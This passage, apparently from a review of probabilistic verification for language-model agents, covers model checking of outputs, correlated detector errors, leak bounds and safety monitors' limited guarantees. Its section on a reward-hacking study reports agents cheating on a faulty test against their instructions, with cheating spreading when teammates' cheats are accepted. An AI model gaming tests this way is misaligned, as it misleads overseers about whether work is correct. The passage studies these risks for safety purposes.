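Summarising the behaviour is unnecessary if the output is short. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, treat every possible text as a state of a Markov chain. The language model supplies the probability of each next token. A scoring program labels the texts, for example by counting gendered words, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a text with a given label.

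Their tool keeps the chain small by following only the most likely tokens at each step, until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a limit. All other tokens lead to one kind of end state, which stands for "anything else". For Google's Gemma model, three tokens cover 90% of the probability on average.

With three tokens per step, there are 59,049 texts of ten tokens. If each step keeps exactly 90% of the probability, these texts cover only 35% of the total probability. Suppose Storm computes a 0.02 probability of a biased text. The true probability can be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.67, because any of the omitted texts might be biased. The result also applies to only one prompt. The method is far from able to handle an agent that writes thousands of tokens and reads the results of its actions.

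### Errors that happen together

Agents often rely on other programs that make mistakes, such as a detector for personal data. Suppose a file passes through two detectors before the agent sends it, and each misses personal data with probability 0.1. The chance of a leak depends on whether they miss the same files:

| | Misses are independent | Both miss the same files | They never miss the same file |
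|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors miss | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |
| At least one misses | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Assuming that two detectors miss independently can underestimate the risk of a leak by a factor of ten if a leak requires both detectors to miss, but by at most 0.01 if one miss is enough. Running the same detector twice on the same file is the extreme case of dependence, because it will probably miss the same thing again.

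In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper limit that holds however the errors are related. In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the removal fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, sensitive data survives in file A with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. In the worst case, the removal fails only when file A is sensitive and file B is not, and the chance of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more would allow this transfer if it assumed independence, but block it if it used the upper limit.

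Finding the exact worst case requires one unknown for every combination of true and false facts, or about 10¹⁵ unknowns for 50 facts. The method keeps only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, which is 1,275 numbers for 50 facts. It then solves a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that the result is never below the exact worst case, though it may be higher. On benchmarks with agents that use a computer terminal, the method balanced blocking violations and letting harmless work continue better than earlier methods did.

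The limit is only as reliable as the error rates used to compute it. An engineer can test a detector on files with known contents and compute a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its miss rate, which is about 3% at 95% confidence if the detector misses nothing in 100 files. This figure may be too low if the agent's files are harder to classify than the test files. It also fails if an attacker can choose files that the detector tends to miss, which the method assumes cannot happen.

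Similar reasoning applies to safety checks that must all succeed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate checks on an agent's plan, its surroundings and its physical movements. If each check holds with probability 0.98, all three hold with probability at least 0.94, whether or not their failures are related. If the same language model runs all the checks, they may fail together. The true probability could then be as high as 0.98, so 0.94 is a valid but conservative lower bound.

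Estimating the 0.98 is harder. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step of an agent depends on the earlier ones, so standard PAC theory, which requires independent samples, doesn't apply to the steps of a run. Whole runs can serve as independent samples if each starts afresh under the same conditions. The estimates also have to be repeated whenever the language model is replaced.

### One language model among 320 agents

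Simulation needs no abstract states, because the language model can make the agents' decisions. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, July 2026) applies this approach to the Schelling model of segregation. Agents of two types live on a grid, and an agent is happy if enough of its neighbours, 70% in this study, are of its own type. Unhappy agents move to a random empty cell. The grid had 400 cells and about 320 agents.

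In the altered version, one agent used a language model to count its similar neighbours, and the rest of the simulation stayed the same. The agent played a member of a team that likes only blue or only red. Its neighbours described themselves with the sentence "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and for each neighbour the language model had to call one of two counting tools.

Blando and colleagues first tested four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on four messages, three times in each role. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

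| Parameters | "I like blue. I do not like red." | Sky beautiful, fire not | Sky beautiful | Three neighbours | Seconds for three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | stuck as red | wrong as red | wrong in both roles | wrong as red | 7.5 |
| 2 billion | correct | wrong as red | correct | stuck in both roles | – |
| 4 billion | correct | correct | correct | correct | 11.7 |
| 9 billion | correct | correct | correct | correct | 15.6 |

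Passing these tests doesn't rule out occasional errors. The language model answers 61 times per simulated run, so a 1% error rate per answer would cause at least one error in 46% of runs. A real neighbourhood can also have eight neighbours instead of three.

The team then used the four-billion-parameter model in the full simulation. The statistical model checker MultiVeStA estimated the share of happy agents at each of 60 steps. The share rose from about 0.65 to nearly 1 both with and without the language model, and MultiVeStA found no significant difference between the two versions. Each version took 20 runs, which lasted a total of 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it.

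This comparison was very unlikely to detect a difference. One agent is about 0.3% of the population, so its happiness changes the overall share of happy agents by about 0.003, while the confidence intervals could be up to 0.1 wide. Its moves can also affect other agents, but a language model that was often wrong might still have passed. If the language model is always right, the two versions follow the same rules. Comparing its 1,220 answers with those of the ordinary counting rule would have tested it more directly.

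The stopping rule also gives no firm guarantee. The audit by Budde and colleagues lists MultiVeStA among the tools that use an unsound method, recomputing a normal interval until it is narrow enough. Nothing in the study's description suggests a different rule. The actual error is probably small, because the share is an average over about 320 agents and varied little between runs. But for 20 runs, Hoeffding's inequality, which is sound, guarantees only a margin of 0.30, not the intended 0.05.

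Getting a sound margin of 0.05 from that inequality takes 738 runs for a single step, or nearly four days at the measured speed. Covering all 60 steps together takes 1,557 runs, or about eight days. If all 320 agents used the language model and the calls ran one after another, even the 738 runs would take more than three years.

### Why a group can behave differently from its members

The Schelling study had only one language model in its simulation, so it couldn't show how such agents influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading language models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could pass it only by cheating, which their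 instructions forbade.

How often agents cheated depended heavily on what they could see:

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates in view | 4% |
| Alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat in view, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in view | 94% |

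Suppose we learn a Markov chain from agents working alone and use it to predict how a team of four will behave. If each agent cheats independently with probability 0.07, at least three of them cheat with probability 0.0013. Now suppose the agents work one after another, and each sees the accepted work of those before it. The first cheats with probability 0.07. Each later agent cheats with probability 0.04 if all previous work was honest and 0.94 if someone has cheated. The probability that at least three cheat is then 0.10, almost 80 times higher.

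The average number of cheaters rises much less, from 0.28 to 0.48, and the probability that anyone cheats falls from 0.25 to 0.18. A chain learned from single agents therefore predicts too many teams with a lone cheater and far too few in which cheating has spread. More logs of single agents wouldn't correct this, because none of them would include a teammate who cheats.

We could add the number of accepted cheats in view to the state and learn the probabilities from teams. For a small team of identical agents who all see the same record, counting would keep the model manageable. But an agent's behavior also depends on what it saw earlier. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. A model that recorded only the current problem and the visible work would put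 both groups in the same state. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

In larger groups, cheating also depends on who can see whose work. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of whom saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that only counts cheaters can't represent this pattern.

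Simulating whole networks would capture the influence between agents, but each network would then count as only one independent sample. Even if all 12 networks had used the same set-up, Okamoto's bound would give an error of 0.39 for the probability that cheating spreads through a network. The thousands of agents inside the networks don't count as independent samples, because they influenced each other.

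The effect also varies between language models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. An estimate from single agents might be accurate in such cases, but we would have to test groups to find out.

### What researchers have tried, and a use that avoids the problem

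Models learned from logs can be useful even without a guarantee. They require no access to the language model's internals, they can predict problems several steps ahead, and an engineer can see which transition caused a warning. ProbGuard's household results show that such predictions can be better than chance, but there is little evidence beyond small tests of this kind.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents, drawn from a search of six databases in May 2026. It found that the guarantees of monitoring methods cover only single steps or short periods. It gives its lowest evidence rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. Writing a formal requirement is also difficult. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34%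 of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

Groups of agents have received even less attention. Koohestani leaves multi-agent stochastic games to future work, and Bensalem and colleagues would solve the open problems in their approach for single agents before extending it to several.

Engineers can avoid most of these difficulties by having the language model write a controller in advance and then checking the controller. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that has to visit three places in order and avoid a moving obstacle. Each move goes as planned with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The language model writes a short list of rules, such as preferring moves that lead closer to the next goal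 and cannot slip onto the obstacle's path. PRISM then checks the rules on each new map before the robot starts, using interval iteration for sound bounds.

The rule lists passed on about 90% of maps the language model had not seen, compared with at most 77% for the alternatives, which included policies from reinforcement learning. Checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than computing a new strategy for the map. If no stored list passes, PRISM identifies the states where runs go wrong and the language model revises its rules. In one example, the worst-case probability of meeting a requirement was 0.793, below the required 0.8, and a new list raised it to 0.822.

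The language model plays no part once the robot starts moving, so the guarantee depends only on the rules and the model of the map, not on the language model's hidden state. In these tests, the obstacle followed a fixed route. But PRISM already computes the worst case over all choices that the rules leave open, so the same check could cover an obstacle that chooses its own moves, provided the larger model fits into memory.
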